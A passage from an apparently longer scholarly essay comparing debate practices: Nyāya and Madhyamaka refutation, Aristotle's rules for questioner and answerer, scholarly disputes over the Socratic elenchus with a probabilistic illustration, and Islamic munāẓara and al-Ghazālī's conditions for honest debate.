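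Interpreters disagree about how much Nāgārjuna is disclaiming. Some think he means only that he has no thesis of the kind his opponent imagines, one whose words have a meaning fixed by their own nature. He would then be making a claim that others can ask him to defend. If he means that he has no thesis at all, he must be able to deny things without affirming anything in their place. People do this in ordinary speech, as when they deny that the number seven is green without supposing that it is some other colour. Sasaki, citing another scholar, lists Nāgārjuna among the Buddhists who rejected jalpa or vitaṇḍā, so he would probably not have accepted the Nyāya label for what he was doing.

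Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century Vedānta philosopher, devoted his *Khaṇḍanakhaṇḍakhādya* to refutation. He takes up Nyāya definitions one by one, including those of knowledge and cause, and argues that each fails. His opponents object that nobody can enter a debate without first accepting that means of knowledge exist. He replies that debaters only have to follow the same rules, and that anyone who tries to change his mind about this is already debating someone who has not accepted that means of knowledge exist. This is a good answer to Vātsyāyana, because one can apply a standard to an opponent's claims without endorsing it. But it also limits what the critic can achieve, since showing that a definition fails the tests his opponents accept does not support Śrīharṣa's own belief in a single, self-revealing consciousness.

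Some Nyāya philosophers also held that a debater can lack a thesis without wanting to win. Keating reports that one of them, Sānātani, accepted truth-seeking debate in which the opposing view stays implicit. Bhāsarvajña classified debates by whether the debaters want to win and whether there is a counter-thesis, which gives four kinds where the manual has three. The fourth is a dispassionate examination of one person's claim by someone who defends nothing. Veṅkaṭanātha, writing in the fourteenth century, disagreed because he thought a dispassionate person would not be satisfied with criticism and would want to learn the truth. He may be right, but someone who wants to know the truth about the well can still start by finding out that the doctor's evidence is weak.

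Modern argumentation theory is closer to Bhāsarvajña on this point. Keating compares Nyāya with pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in the Netherlands. It treats argument as an attempt to resolve a difference of opinion by reasonable rules. In a "mixed" difference, two people defend opposed claims. In a "non-mixed" one, one person makes a claim and the other doubts it. The theory accepts both as legitimate and forbids fallacies in both, including by the doubter.

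Keating thinks Nyāya has an advantage over pragma-dialectics, in which the test of a claim is whether it is acceptable to the participants under their rules, not whether it is true. Harvey Siegel and John Biro object that a group of white racists could follow every rule and agree that one of them should not vote for a black candidate. In vāda, their shared prejudice would not count as a reason, because reasons must come from genuine means of knowledge. This requirement gives an outsider grounds for saying that the group has reached the wrong conclusion. It would not help the group notice its mistake, since each member takes the prejudice for knowledge and nobody would challenge it.

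## Dividing duties between questioner and answerer in Aristotle

Aristotle (384–322 BCE) describes a game in which only the answerer defends a thesis, whereas both sides do in a Nyāya vāda. The questioner attacks the thesis without having to defend anything himself. Unlike in vitaṇḍā, this does not entitle him to use tricks.

In book 8 of the *Topics*, Aristotle sets out the duties of each side. He says a learner should always state what he thinks, because nobody is trying to teach him falsehoods (8.5). In a competition, the questioner must seem to be making progress, and the answerer must seem unaffected. But no one had handed down rules for what an answerer should grant when people debate to examine a claim, so Aristotle proposes his own.

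### A game of six questions

The questioner opens by asking whether something is so or not. The answerer chooses a side, which becomes her thesis, and the questioner tries to refute it using only yes-or-no questions (8.2). For example, he can't ask how many meanings "good" has, but he can ask whether it means this or that.

Mendonça (2024), in *Vencedores e derrotados no debate dialético de acordo com Aristóteles*, takes as an example the question of whether it is right to eat animals. Suppose the answerer's thesis is that it is right to kill animals for food. The game might go like this:

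1. The questioner asks whether animals can feel pain, and she says yes.
2. He asks whether it is wrong to beat a dog for fun. She says yes.
3. He asks whether it is wrong to starve a horse to save money on hay. She says yes again.
4. He asks whether it is always wrong, then, to make an animal suffer. She says no, because a vet who sets a dog's broken leg hurts the dog and does nothing wrong.
5. He asks whether it is wrong to make an animal suffer except for its own good. She can't think of a counterexample, so she says yes.
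6. He asks whether killing an animal for food makes it suffer for somebody else's benefit. She says yes.

The questioner now states his conclusion, that it is not right to kill animals for food. Aristotle advises him not to phrase it as a question, because if the answerer shook her head, onlookers would think his argument had failed (8.2).

The answerer should have said at the end that a quick death may cause no suffering. That would have left the questioner with an argument only against painful slaughter. According to Aristotle, the questioner should make the answerer say the most implausible things that follow from her thesis, and the answerer should make it appear that the thesis is to blame for them, not her (8.4). He adds that choosing a bad thesis is a different mistake from defending one badly. Here the answerer is to blame, whether or not eating animals is wrong.

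### What the answerer should grant

The answerer may grant premises she does not believe. She compares the plausibility of each premise with that of the conclusion the questioner wants. She knows this conclusion from the start because it contradicts her thesis. Aristotle reasons that a good argument starts from claims that people accept more readily than its conclusion (8.5).

| Answerer's thesis | Questioner's conclusion | What she should grant |
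|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Implausible | Anything plausible, and anything less implausible than the conclusion |
| Implausible | Plausible | Only what is more plausible than the conclusion |
| Neither | Neither | Anything that seems true, and anything more plausible than the conclusion |

Suppose, to simplify, that we measure a claim's plausibility by how many people in a hundred accept it. If 80 accept the thesis and 20 accept the conclusion, the answerer should grant a premise that only 30 accept. If 20 accept the thesis and 80 accept the conclusion, she should refuse even a premise that 70 accept, because an argument does little to support a conclusion that people already trust more than its premises.

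One weakness of this rule is that it tests premises one at a time. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 accept each of two premises and 20 accept the conclusion. Under the rule, the answerer should grant each premise, because each has more supporters than the conclusion. But if people who accept one premise are no more or less likely than anyone else to accept the other, only 9 people accept both, fewer than accept the conclusion.

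A premise usually counts as plausible if people in general find it plausible. But if the answerer is defending someone else's opinion, she should answer as that person would. Someone who defends Heraclitus's claim that good and evil are the same will refuse to grant that contraries cannot belong to the same thing at the same time, even if she believes that they cannot. When she sees that a plausible premise will refute the thesis, she should say so, so that nobody can blame her for missing it (8.6). She may also ask what a question means (8.7), which Euthydemus would not let Socrates do.

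Once the answerer has granted several cases, the questioner may ask her to grant the generalisation or produce a counterexample. Aristotle does not let him demand a counterexample before he has given any cases himself (8.2). Her counterexample should not be the case in dispute, unless that case is the only one of its kind, as two is the only even prime number. So she cannot answer the fifth question by saying "except when we kill them for food". She also may not exploit a second meaning of a word, as people do when they object that a man can have a foot that is not his own because a cook may have one in his kitchen. If her counterexample is good, the questioner removes that case from the generalisation and asks again, as he did after she mentioned the vet.

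In Aristotle's view, an answerer is ill-tempered if she refuses a well-supported generalisation without offering a counterexample or a counter-argument, because this wrecks the reasoning (8.8). Even a counter-argument may not justify the refusal. People found Zeno's argument that motion is impossible hard to answer, but that was no reason to stop saying that things move.

An answerer must grant a generalisation drawn from cases unless they can give a counterexample. Without this rule, an answerer could refuse every generalisation and never lose, because a few cases never prove one. But the rule also forces an answerer who can't think of a counterexample in time to grant a generalisation that may be false. Mendonça points out that the debaters' skill limits how well the game tests a thesis.

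### What the questioner may hide

Before he speaks, the questioner chooses his line of attack and arranges his questions in his head. A philosopher working alone also chooses a line of attack, but Aristotle says that arranging questions concerns only the dialectician (8.1), who has to get his premises from another person.

The questioner may ask for premises beyond those that yield his conclusion. These can support a generalisation, add bulk, make the argument clearer or conceal where it is going. In the passage Mendonça translates (155b18–28), Aristotle says that people use concealment for the sake of contest, but that it is necessary because dialectic is always directed at somebody else.

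A questioner who conceals where his questions lead can get more honest answers. In the game about animals, if the questioner had begun with the fifth question, the answerer would have seen the refutation coming and looked for a reason to refuse. Because he asked about the dog and the horse first, she gave her opinion of each case before she had much motive to distort it.

Aristotle calls a questioner who keeps asking one thing for a long time a bad inquirer (8.2). If the answerer is answering, the questioner is babbling or repeating himself, since an argument needs only a few premises. If she is not answering, he should rebuke her or break off the discussion.

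### The bad partner

According to Aristotle, the questioner and answerer in dialectic have a common work, and whoever obstructs it is a bad partner (8.11). Contestants have no such common aim, because only one of them can win. A questioner is a bad partner if he asks contentious questions, and an answerer is one if she refuses to grant what is obvious or doesn't grasp the question.

Scholars disagree about whether the bad partner is incompetent or malicious. Mendonça thinks the Greek word *phaulos* here describes a person of bad character, who deliberately uses his skill to harm the other debater. This reading suits the contentious questioner, but an answerer who fails to grasp a question may be slow rather than malicious. A judge can see that the answerer has obstructed the work without deciding which she is.

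Because the result depends on both people, Aristotle judges the questioner separately from his argument. Suppose the answerer refuses to admit that beating a dog for fun is wrong. The questioner may then have to build his case from strange premises that she accepts. His argument will be bad, but he may have argued as well as anyone could against her. If she grants contradictory claims, or grants only the point at issue, she is responsible for the faulty argument that results.

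Taken by itself, an argument is open to criticism on five grounds:

- no conclusion follows from its premises, most of which are false or implausible, and no additions or removals would help;
- its conclusion is irrelevant to the thesis;
- it needs extra premises that are weaker than those the questioner asked for and less plausible than the conclusion;
- it contains premises that it does not need;
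- its premises are less credible than its conclusion, or harder to prove.

An unfinished argument can therefore be better than a finished one if it needs only plausible premises to complete it and the finished argument relies on silly premises.

Aristotle says that it is sometimes necessary to attack the speaker instead of the thesis when the answerer becomes abusive and lies in wait for the questioner. Mendonça takes this as a legitimate way to bring the answerer back within the rules. He reports that another scholar, Robin Smith, thinks that such an answerer forces the questioner into contentious tactics. The end of the *Topics* supports Smith's reading, where Aristotle advises against arguing with everyone, since argument with some people is bound to degenerate (8.14). He says that it is fair to try anything to reach the conclusion against somebody who will try anything to avoid seeming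 beaten, but that it is not good form.

Even good partners will sometimes refute a true thesis. Aristotle says that people hold these debates for practice and examination, not teaching, so they must sometimes argue to false conclusions and from false premises (8.11). Dow (2021), in *Dialectic, Persuasion and Science in Aristotle*, argues that the practice is valuable because it develops skills needed in real inquiry. Smith compares the game to fencing, which someone can enjoy without any interest in fighting with swords. Dow thinks target practice is a closer comparison, because the game penalises the same faults that matter in inquiry and persuasion. Dow's comparison is convincing for the rule against premises that are less plausible than the conclusion, but less so for concealment, which is of no use to someone inquiring alone.

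### Sophistical refutations

Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations* deals with arguments that only seem to refute. In chapter 2, Aristotle distinguishes four kinds of argument (Hasper's translation, in Rapp and Hasper, *Fallacious Arguments in Ancient Philosophy*, 2013). Didactic arguments start from the principles of a subject, which a student should take on trust. Dialectical arguments use reputable opinions to refute a thesis. Examinative arguments test somebody who claims knowledge, using his own views or what anyone with that knowledge must know. Eristic arguments start from premises that only seem reputable, or only seem to reach their conclusion.

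Competitors most want to be seen to refute their opponent. Failing that, they try to expose a falsehood, lead him into a paradox, or make him speak ungrammatically or repeat himself (chapter 3), although catching a grammatical error teaches them nothing about the thesis.

Aristotle also distinguishes eristic people, who want victory itself, from sophists, who want a reputation for wisdom because they can make money from it (chapter 11, 171b22–34). Both may use the same arguments. The difference matters to whoever sets the rewards, because abolishing fees would remove the sophist's motive but not the eristic's.

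Six of Aristotle's thirteen fallacies depend on wording. One of these, combination, arises when words mean different things depending on how a listener groups them. For example, "a man who is sitting can walk" is true if it means that he has the ability to walk, but false if it means that he can sit and walk at once.

The fallacy of the consequence reverses a conditional. Someone with a fever is hot, but it doesn't follow that anyone who is hot has a fever. Accusers reason this way when they infer that a man is an adulterer because he dresses well and goes out at night.

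In the fallacy of many questions, a questioner treats several questions as one. He might point to a group of things, some good and some bad, and ask whether they are all good or all not good. Either answer is wrong about some of them. This fallacy is especially dangerous in a game of yes-or-no questions. The answerer should reply about each thing separately.

### Whether anybody loses

The French scholar Jacques Brunschwig argued in 1986 that Aristotle was trying to describe dialectic without winners and losers. His best evidence is the passage on the common work, which contrasts dialectic with contests that only one person can win. Aristotle's separate judgements of the questioner, answerer and argument also support this reading, since an answerer who defends a hard thesis and grants only what she should has done her job even if the thesis is refuted.

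Aristotle's advice on concealment is harder to reconcile with the idea that the debaters share a goal. According to Mendonça, Brunschwig admitted that some of the tricks Aristotle allows look like stratagems of war, and treated them as slips. Mendonça replies that a technique suited to contests can also have a fair use. He compares the debaters to relay runners, who share a goal while each tries to outdo the rest. But relay runners all want the same result, whereas the questioner wants to refute the thesis and the answerer wants to save it.

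Mendonça's defence works for concealment that hides only the direction of the argument, because the answerer can still judge each premise on its merits. It does not work for another tactic in 8.1, where Aristotle recommends padding an argument with useless material, as people do when they draw false geometrical diagrams, because the falsehood is hard to find among so many details (157a1–5). He notes that a questioner can slip in, unnoticed, a premise that nobody would grant on its own. Mendonça suggests that the useless premises might clarify earlier ones, but this does not explain the comparison with false diagrams. If the answerer grants a premise because she did not notice it, the questioner has outplayed her without fairly testing the thesis.

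In *Antilogic*, Castelnérac and Marion (2013) reconstruct ten rules for the debating games that Greek philosophers played, drawing on Plato's dialogues and Aristotle's *Topics* and *Sophistical Refutations*. The answerer commits herself to a thesis *A* and then, by her answers, to further statements *B*₁, *B*₂, …, *B*ₙ. Together these make up her "scoreboard". The questioner wins if he infers from the further statements that *A* is false, which shows that she has contradicted herself. She wins if she avoids this. He may not add statements of his own, because she could then escape the contradiction by disowning them. The rules also limit the length of the game and forbid delaying tactics and fallacies.

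Castelnérac and Marion call their conclusions "rather conjectural", since earlier handbooks are lost and Aristotle may have altered the practice he describes. As evidence for a time limit, they cite Aristotle's view that the worst kind of objection is one that would take longer to answer than the discussion allows (8.10). They also cite 158a25–30 as evidence for a ban on delay. Such a ban makes sense, because a time limit gives the answerer a reason to stall, but in that passage Aristotle criticises a questioner for asking too long.

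Castelnérac and Marion's winning rule also gives less information than Aristotle's separate judgements. An answerer who refused every generalisation would never contradict herself, so she would win unless somebody made her produce a counterexample. They think these games may sometimes have had a referee, and an honest questioner would need one under their rule.

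## Judging what a Socratic refutation proves

Under the rules that Castelnérac and Marion reconstruct, the questioner wins once the answerer has contradicted herself. The contradiction is enough for a judge to name the winner, but the judge needs more to decide whether the thesis is false. Socrates refutes people from their own answers, a method known as the *elenchus*. In Plato's dialogues, he often seems to treat a thesis refuted this way as disproved, and scholars disagree about what, if anything, justifies that conclusion.

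### From inconsistency to falsehood

Gregory Vlastos, a historian of Greek philosophy, set out the standard form of the elenchus in his 1983 paper *The Socratic Elenchus*. It has four steps:

1. The answerer asserts a thesis, *p*.
2. She grants further premises, *q* and *r*, for which Socrates does not argue.
3. Socrates shows, and she agrees, that *q* and *r* together entail not-*p*.
4. Socrates tells her that *p* is false.

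Step 4 does not follow from the others. Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and the refutation rules out only the one in which all three are true. Of the seven that remain, *p* is false in four and true in three. The answerer can therefore keep *p* if she gives up *q* or *r*. *Socratic Method* (Benson 2009) starts from Vlastos's question of how Socrates can claim to have proved *p* false when he has shown only that it is inconsistent with premises he has not defended.

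In the *Protagoras* (332a–333b), Protagoras says that wisdom and temperance are different. He then grants that each thing has only one opposite, and that folly is the opposite of both wisdom and temperance. Socrates acknowledges that there is a choice by asking which claim they should give up, that each thing has one opposite or that wisdom and temperance differ. He then concludes that wisdom and temperance are the same. Potter objects in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* that Socrates has not shown which of the claims is false. Protagoras could have answered that "folly" has two opposites because it has two senses, just as "old" is the opposite of both "young" and "new".

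A Socratic refutation also brings in no new evidence. In the Athenian courts, an elenchus was a proof that exposed an opponent's fault. It usually rested on witnesses or other evidence from outside the exchange between the two parties, according to Mafra's *Refutação do discurso* (2008). Socrates, however, says he needs only one witness, the person he is talking to (*Gorgias* 474a). Unlike the doctor and the engineer, who learned something about the well by walking to the mill, Socrates and his answerer learn only how the answerer's existing opinions fit together.

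### The refutation of Polus

Socrates makes the remark about the single witness to Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric. Polus admires Archelaus, who murdered his way to the throne of Macedon, and maintains that suffering injustice is worse than doing it. But he admits that doing it is more shameful, and Socrates uses this admission against him (474c–475e). *Was Polus Refuted?* (2005) sets out the argument roughly as follows:

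1. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
2. Whatever is shameful is so because it is painful or bad.
3. So whatever is more shameful is more painful or worse.
4. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.
5. So doing injustice is worse than suffering it.

Socrates gets Polus to accept the claim about shameful things by first asking about fine ones. He suggests that people call bodies, colours, sounds and laws fine because they are useful or pleasant, and Polus agrees that shameful things must be the reverse, harmful or painful.

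Socrates then turns to punishment (476a–479e). A wrongdoer who receives a just punishment undergoes something just and therefore fine. It is not pleasant, so it must benefit him, and Socrates says it rids his soul of injustice as medicine rids the body of disease. Archelaus is therefore worse off for having escaped punishment. Socrates asks whether he has not proved that what he said was true, and Polus replies that it appears so. This exchange is strong evidence for Vlastos's step 4, because Socrates claims to have proved his own view true, not just to have caught Polus in a contradiction.

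In an earlier paper (1967), Vlastos had argued that this proof has a gap. As *Did Vlastos Refute the Refutation of Polus?* (2005) explains, whether something is painful depends on who feels the pain. Socrates says that beautiful bodies please the people who look at them (474d). By the same standard, a shameful act should pain the people who see it or hear about it. But when he asks whether doing injustice is more painful than suffering it, he compares the wrongdoer with the victim, and the victim suffers more. Suppose a man cheats his orphaned nephew. The neighbours may find it more painful to think about what the uncle did than about what the nephew lost. If so, their pain could explain why doing injustice is more shameful, and it would not follow that doing it is worse.

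The word "worse" causes similar trouble. An act may be shameful because it is bad for the city, while the man who commits it does very well. Polus is talking about which is worse for the person concerned, so Socrates needs to show that injustice harms the wrongdoer.

*Challenge Reiterated* (2005) defends the argument on the grounds that Socrates could reasonably assume that things attract people only because they are in some way pleasant or good, and repel them only because they are painful or bad. If a shameful act is one that repels the person who might do it, the relevant pain is that person's own, and Socrates was right to compare the wrongdoer with the victim. But then Polus would have had no reason to grant that doing injustice is more shameful, because he had just said that he would rather do it than suffer it (474b).

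In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus admits that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it. Callicles says Polus admitted this only because he was ashamed to say what he thought (482c–e). If Callicles is right, the refutation does not even show that Polus's beliefs are inconsistent. A judge should check that the premises entail the conclusion and that the answerer meant what he granted, because the answerer's agreement doesn't establish either.

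### Whether people's beliefs are true enough

Before he refutes Polus, Socrates tells him that everybody, Polus included, believes that doing injustice is worse than suffering it (474b). Polus denies it. Vlastos explains Socrates' claim by attributing to him the assumption that anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation. If Polus protects his thesis by withdrawing a premise, Socrates can look for other premises that Polus accepts and refute him again.

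A judge cannot tell from this assumption which belief is false. A person with a true moral belief may also hold false ones that entail its negation, and Socrates could use those to refute him. But the assumption does imply that anyone whose moral beliefs are consistent has no false ones, because a false one would be inconsistent with some of the true ones. Vlastos therefore adds that Socrates' own moral beliefs have survived years of testing and are consistent. It follows that they are all true, including any premises he shares with the answerer. Haslanger, in *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus*, accordingly adapts Vlastos's pattern so that the refutation must start from beliefs that both Socrates and the answerer accept.

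This reasoning would close the gap if Socrates' beliefs were consistent, but the only evidence for that is his record in debate. The philosopher Donald Davidson observed that in the early dialogues the other person always turns out to have the inconsistent opinions (reported in Gjesdal 2014, *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*), but Plato wrote both parts. And if Vlastos is right about Polus, Socrates won at least one debate with a bad argument. Socrates says that nobody he has met can deny his view without looking ridiculous (509a), but an unfair refutation can also make people look ridiculous.

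Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, grants that removing inconsistencies may as easily reduce our knowledge as increase it, since we may discard the true belief and keep the false one. He still thinks the elenchus can lead to truth, because there is, in a phrase that Gjesdal quotes, "enough truth in everyone" to give us hope of learning what a good life is. This fits his wider theory of belief, which holds that a belief is about a particular thing only if the person has many other, mostly true, beliefs about it. If a man told us that the well was poisoned, but also that it had feathers and laid eggs, we would decide that he was talking about a hen. So nobody can be wrong about almost everything, and someone with a false belief will usually also hold many true ones that may contradict it.

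Davidson thus supports Vlastos's assumption without relying on Socrates' record. He also points out that Socrates insists that people say what they really think. This insistence makes sense if Socrates expects to find truth among people's actual beliefs. If he wanted only to show that some sentences are inconsistent, he wouldn't need anyone to believe them.

Davidson's argument is less helpful for judging a single refutation. If 950 of a person's 1,000 beliefs are true, the 50 false ones could all be about justice. Slave-owners might agree that slavery is just and hold no beliefs that contradict it. We could still understand them, because they would be right about who the slaves were and what work the slaves did.

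*Socratic Elenchus and the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that the problem can be solved only if consistency is sufficient for truth, and that Socrates presupposes that it is. But two people can each have consistent beliefs and still contradict each other, in which case they cannot both be right.

### What the answerer can give up

Richard Kraut, replying to Vlastos in 1983, held that Socrates may prove *p* false from *q* and *r* without arguing for them, provided that they are good enough premises. This view needs no assumption about hidden true beliefs. Kraut pointed out that every proof rests on premises that it does not prove. If Socrates had to prove *q* first, he would need further premises, then others to prove those, and so on without end, and by this standard nobody has proved anything in geometry either.

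Kraut is right that an undefended premise is not a fault in itself. But an answerer may be as sure of her thesis *p* as of the premise *q*, and Kraut's reply gives her no reason to give up *p*. People accept a surprising theorem in geometry because they are even surer of the axioms. Polus starts out sure that successful tyrants are happy, and he has probably never considered whether everything fine is either pleasant or useful. He could reasonably take the contradiction as evidence against that premise. *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003) accordingly takes the central issue to be what justifies Socrates and the answerer in thinking the extra premises true.

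Benson thinks that Socrates never claims such a justification. On his reading, Socrates requires only that the answerer believe the premises and the thesis. In the *Laches*, for example, Laches believes that a man who dives into wells without skill is braver than an expert diver, and that is enough for Socrates to use the claim as a premise (193c). Since the thesis and the premises have the same standing, the refutation shows only that they are not all true.

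According to Benson, showing that the answerer contradicts himself is enough for Socrates' purpose, which is to test whether the answerer has the knowledge he claims. A person with that knowledge would not contradict himself. Benson counts 34 people Socrates talks with in these dialogues and 21 whose wisdom he examines. None of the 21 passes, though only seven come to accept that they are ignorant.

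An advantage of this account is that a judge can apply it without knowing the answer to the question in dispute. Brown, in *Socratic Methods*, similarly argues that Socrates could be an expert at testing people's knowledge of a subject without being an expert on it. But the account is hard to reconcile with Socrates' claim to have proved his view to Polus. It also depends on a demanding idea of knowledge, as Benson acknowledges. An author may believe every sentence in her book and also believe that so long a book must contain a mistake. Her beliefs are inconsistent, yet she may know most of what she wrote. The doctor also seemed to contradict herself about the well, but her claim was true. A contradiction may be a good reason to doubt that someone has mastered a subject, but it is a much weaker reason to reject a particular claim they made.

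Benson also accepts that people hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Charmides, for example, is repeating something he has heard when he offers his third definition of temperance, and he is not sure what it means. Benson finds no evidence that Socrates gives weight to such differences. But a judge can, and can also consider how likely each statement was to be true before the refutation began.

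### Illustration: how much a refutation should change a judge's mind

Suppose a judge thinks that *p* has a probability of 0.6, that *q* and *r* each have a probability of 0.9, and that the three are independent. The probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486, so the probability that at least one is false is 0.514. Once the judge learns from the refutation that they are not all true, the probability that *p* is false rises from 0.4 to 0.4 ÷ 0.514, or about 0.78. The probability that *q* is false rises from 0.1 to 0.1 ÷ 0.514, or about 0.19.

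If all three are independent and each has a 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that they are not all true is 0.271. Given that they are not all true, each is false with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.271, or about 0.37.

| Statement | Probability that it is false before the refutation | Probability that it is false afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, when it starts weaker than *q* and *r* | 0.40 | 0.78 |
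| *q* or *r*, in the same case | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| *p*, *q* or *r*, when all start equal | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The probabilities in each case add up to more than one because more than one statement may be false. When all three statements start out equally probable, the judge should become less confident in each but still think each is more likely true than false. With premises as good as these, a refutation makes the thesis more likely false than true only if the thesis's starting probability was below about 0.84.

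Benson notes that Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith argue that repeated refutations may achieve more than a single one. The calculation supports them if the premises change. If Socrates refutes the weaker thesis again from two new premises, each with an independent 0.9 probability of being true, the probability that the thesis is false rises from 0.78 to about 0.95. If he reuses *q* and replaces only *r*, the probability rises only to 0.86, because a mistake in *q* would undermine both refutations.

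All of these figures assume that the premises entail not-*p*. Suppose the judge gives Polus's thesis a probability of 0.6 and his premises 0.9, but thinks the argument has only an even chance of being valid. Her probability for not-*p* should then be 0.59, the average of 0.78 (the figure for a valid argument) and 0.40 (her starting probability). If she accepts Vlastos's objection about whose pain counts, she should leave it at 0.40, even though Polus agreed to every step.

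## Relying on rules and on character in Islamic disputation

When Polus loses to Socrates, a judge may doubt one of the premises, the reasoning or the conclusion. Muslim theorists of disputation gave the questioner a separate move for each of these doubts. They also wrote about how debaters ought to behave, so we can use their work to compare how rules and good character each help keep a debate honest.

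The older discipline, *jadal* (dialectic), governed debates in theology and law. Jurists argued over the points on which their schools disagreed, and eleventh-century scholars such as al-Shīrāzī and al-Juwaynī wrote manuals for them. *The Art of Debate in Islam* (Arif, 2020) cites the historian George Makdisi's view that scholars established their pre-eminence in a field through disputation, which means that a debater's career was at stake as well as a point of law.

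Shams al-Dīn al-Samarqandī, working in the late thirteenth century, knew this legal tradition well. *Shams al-Din al-Samarqandi's Two Unknown Commentaries on al-Nasafi* identifies him as the author of two anonymous commentaries on juristic disputation. *Sequencing Critical Moves for Ethical Argumentation Practice* (Oruç, Üzelgün and Sadek, 2023) explains that he reworked jadal so that its principles applied to any subject. He called the result *ādāb al-baḥth*, the manners of inquiry, and according to *Post-Samarqandi Ottoman Argumentation Theory* he claimed to have discovered the science. The practice itself is usually called *munāẓara*, literally "looking into something together".

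### Three ways to attack a proof

In munāẓara, a claimant offers a proof of his thesis and a questioner tests it. They first settle what their terms mean. If the claimant is only reporting someone else's opinion, the questioner may ask him to show that the report is accurate, but not to defend the opinion. Once the claimant offers a proof, the questioner has three moves.

| Move | What it attacks | What the questioner must supply | What the claimant must do next |
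|---|---|---|---|
| Denial (*manʿ*) | A premise | Nothing, though he may give a reason for doubt | Prove the premise, show that it is evident or already granted, or offer another proof |
| Demolition (*naqḍ*) | The proof as a whole | Evidence of a flaw | Answer the evidence or offer another proof |
| Counter-proof (*muʿāraḍa*) | The thesis | A proof of the opposite | Become the questioner and attack the counter-proof |

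Scholars often translate *naqḍ* as "refutation", but unlike a Socratic refutation, it challenges only the proof offered for a thesis, since a bad proof can have a true conclusion.

The questioner's burden of proof depends on what his move commits him to. If he denies a premise, he is saying only that he is not convinced, so he does not have to prove anything. But he may not deny what is evident or what he has already granted. If he says that the whole proof is flawed, he must support that accusation. If he offers a counter-proof, he is making his own claim and must defend it, so the two debaters exchange roles.

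The ADAB project's *Response to Answers by Prof. Shahid Rahman for the Expert Consultation Sessions* sets out al-Samarqandī's own example, a proof that the cosmos is eternal because it is God's work and God's work is eternal. The questioner refutes the proof by pointing out that everyday events are also God's work and do not last.

The same moves work in law. Suppose a man borrows a mule and takes good care of it, but lightning kills it. The claimant says that the borrower must pay the owner the mule's value, and offers this proof:

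1. The borrower was holding another person's property.
2. Anyone who holds another person's property must pay for it if it is destroyed.
3. So the borrower must pay.

The questioner denies the second premise and asks why the duty should not fall only on people who were careless. The claimant must now prove the premise. Showing that carelessness is the wrong test would not be enough, because there may be other reasons to doubt that every holder must pay. He argues instead that whoever holds a thing must return it, and that whoever cannot return it must give its value.

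The questioner then tries to demolish the proof. Suppose a neighbour had been looking after the mule as a favour. He too would have had to give it back, so by the same reasoning he would have to pay if lightning killed it. But both debaters accept that he would owe nothing. The claimant therefore limits his premise to people who hold property for their own benefit. The questioner replies that someone who hires a mule also benefits from it, and both debaters accept that he does not pay for lightning either. The claimant limits the premise again, to people who benefit without paying, which leaves his thesis unchanged but makes his reason for it much more exact.

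Finally, the questioner offers a counter-proof. He argues that the owner agreed to let the borrower take the mule, and that someone who holds a thing with its owner's consent does not have to pay for a loss he did not cause, so the borrower owes nothing. The claimant, now acting as questioner, denies the second premise, because an owner may agree to lend a mule without agreeing to bear the loss if it dies. The original questioner must then prove that premise or give up his counter-proof.

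A claimant may offer more than one proof, and the questioner may attack each in the same three ways. According to al-Samarqandī, the debate can end in two ways. If the claimant's proofs lead back to something the questioner has to accept, the questioner must concede (*ilzām*). Otherwise, the claimant runs out of proofs and falls silent (*ifḥām*). Changing the subject also counts as a sign of defeat. A claimant who can't prove his thesis loses even if it is true and the borrower does owe the money.

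### Taking over the claimant's job

Suppose the questioner, instead of denying the second premise about the mule, had immediately tried to prove that only careless people must pay. The claimant had not yet defended the premise, so the questioner would have been doing the claimant's job. Munāẓara scholars called this fault usurpation (*ghaṣb*). Ṭāshköprüzāde, a sixteenth-century Ottoman judge whose manual Arif translates, says it leads to disorder. It also confuses the burden of proof, because if the questioner's argument failed, listeners might think the premise was sound although nobody had defended it. The questioner may argue against the premise once the claimant has argued for it, so the rule may delay a good argument, but usually not for long.

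Three other faults have names that suggest bad character. According to Oruç and colleagues, a questioner who doubts an incontrovertible premise without giving an argument commits arrogance, and a debater who insists on a claim without supporting it commits subjugation. A questioner who argues against the thesis straight away commits hastiness. But, as with Aristotle's bad partner, a judge can detect all three by checking the moves.

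The theorists disagreed about the order in which a questioner should make his moves. Al-Samarqandī recommended denial, then demolition, then counter-proof, so that the claimant can repair his argument before he faces the strongest attack. Mullā Ḥanafī, a later commentator, put demolition first, since there is little point in examining the premises of a proof that does not work. In the dispute over the mule, his order would have saved the claimant from defending a premise he soon had to change. The Ottoman scholar Sāçaqlīzāde began with denial but went straight to the counter-proof, because he thought the questioner's main task was to reject the thesis.

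Oruç and colleagues link each order of moves to the virtues a debater needs to follow it. Al-Samarqandī's order, for example, requires patience and humility, because the questioner must hold back his strongest move. A related paper, *The Virtuous Arguer as a Virtuous Sequencer* (Oruç, Sadek and Küçükural, 2023), argues that assessing the order of moves involves assessing both the procedure and the person. This seems right, but a judge cannot infer the virtue from the order, because a spiteful questioner could also begin with denials, hoping to wear the claimant out.

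### Al-Ghazālī's lost object

None of these rules requires a debater to volunteer a fact that hurts his own case. About two centuries before al-Samarqandī, the theologian and jurist al-Ghazālī (1058–1111) had criticised the older rules of jadal for excusing this kind of silence. He had studied under al-Juwaynī and knew the practice from the inside. Al-Ghazālī, in *The Book of Knowledge*, the first part of his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, accepts that debate can be a religious duty, but only under eight conditions:

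1. The debater has fulfilled the duties that fall on him personally.
2. No more important public duty needs his attention.
3. He is able and entitled to form his own legal opinion.
4. The case is real or likely to arise.
5. The debate takes place in private if possible.
6. He looks for the truth as someone looks for a lost object.
7. He lets his opponent change arguments, and does not use the rules of dialectic to avoid admitting what he knows.
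8. He debates with people from whom he expects to learn.

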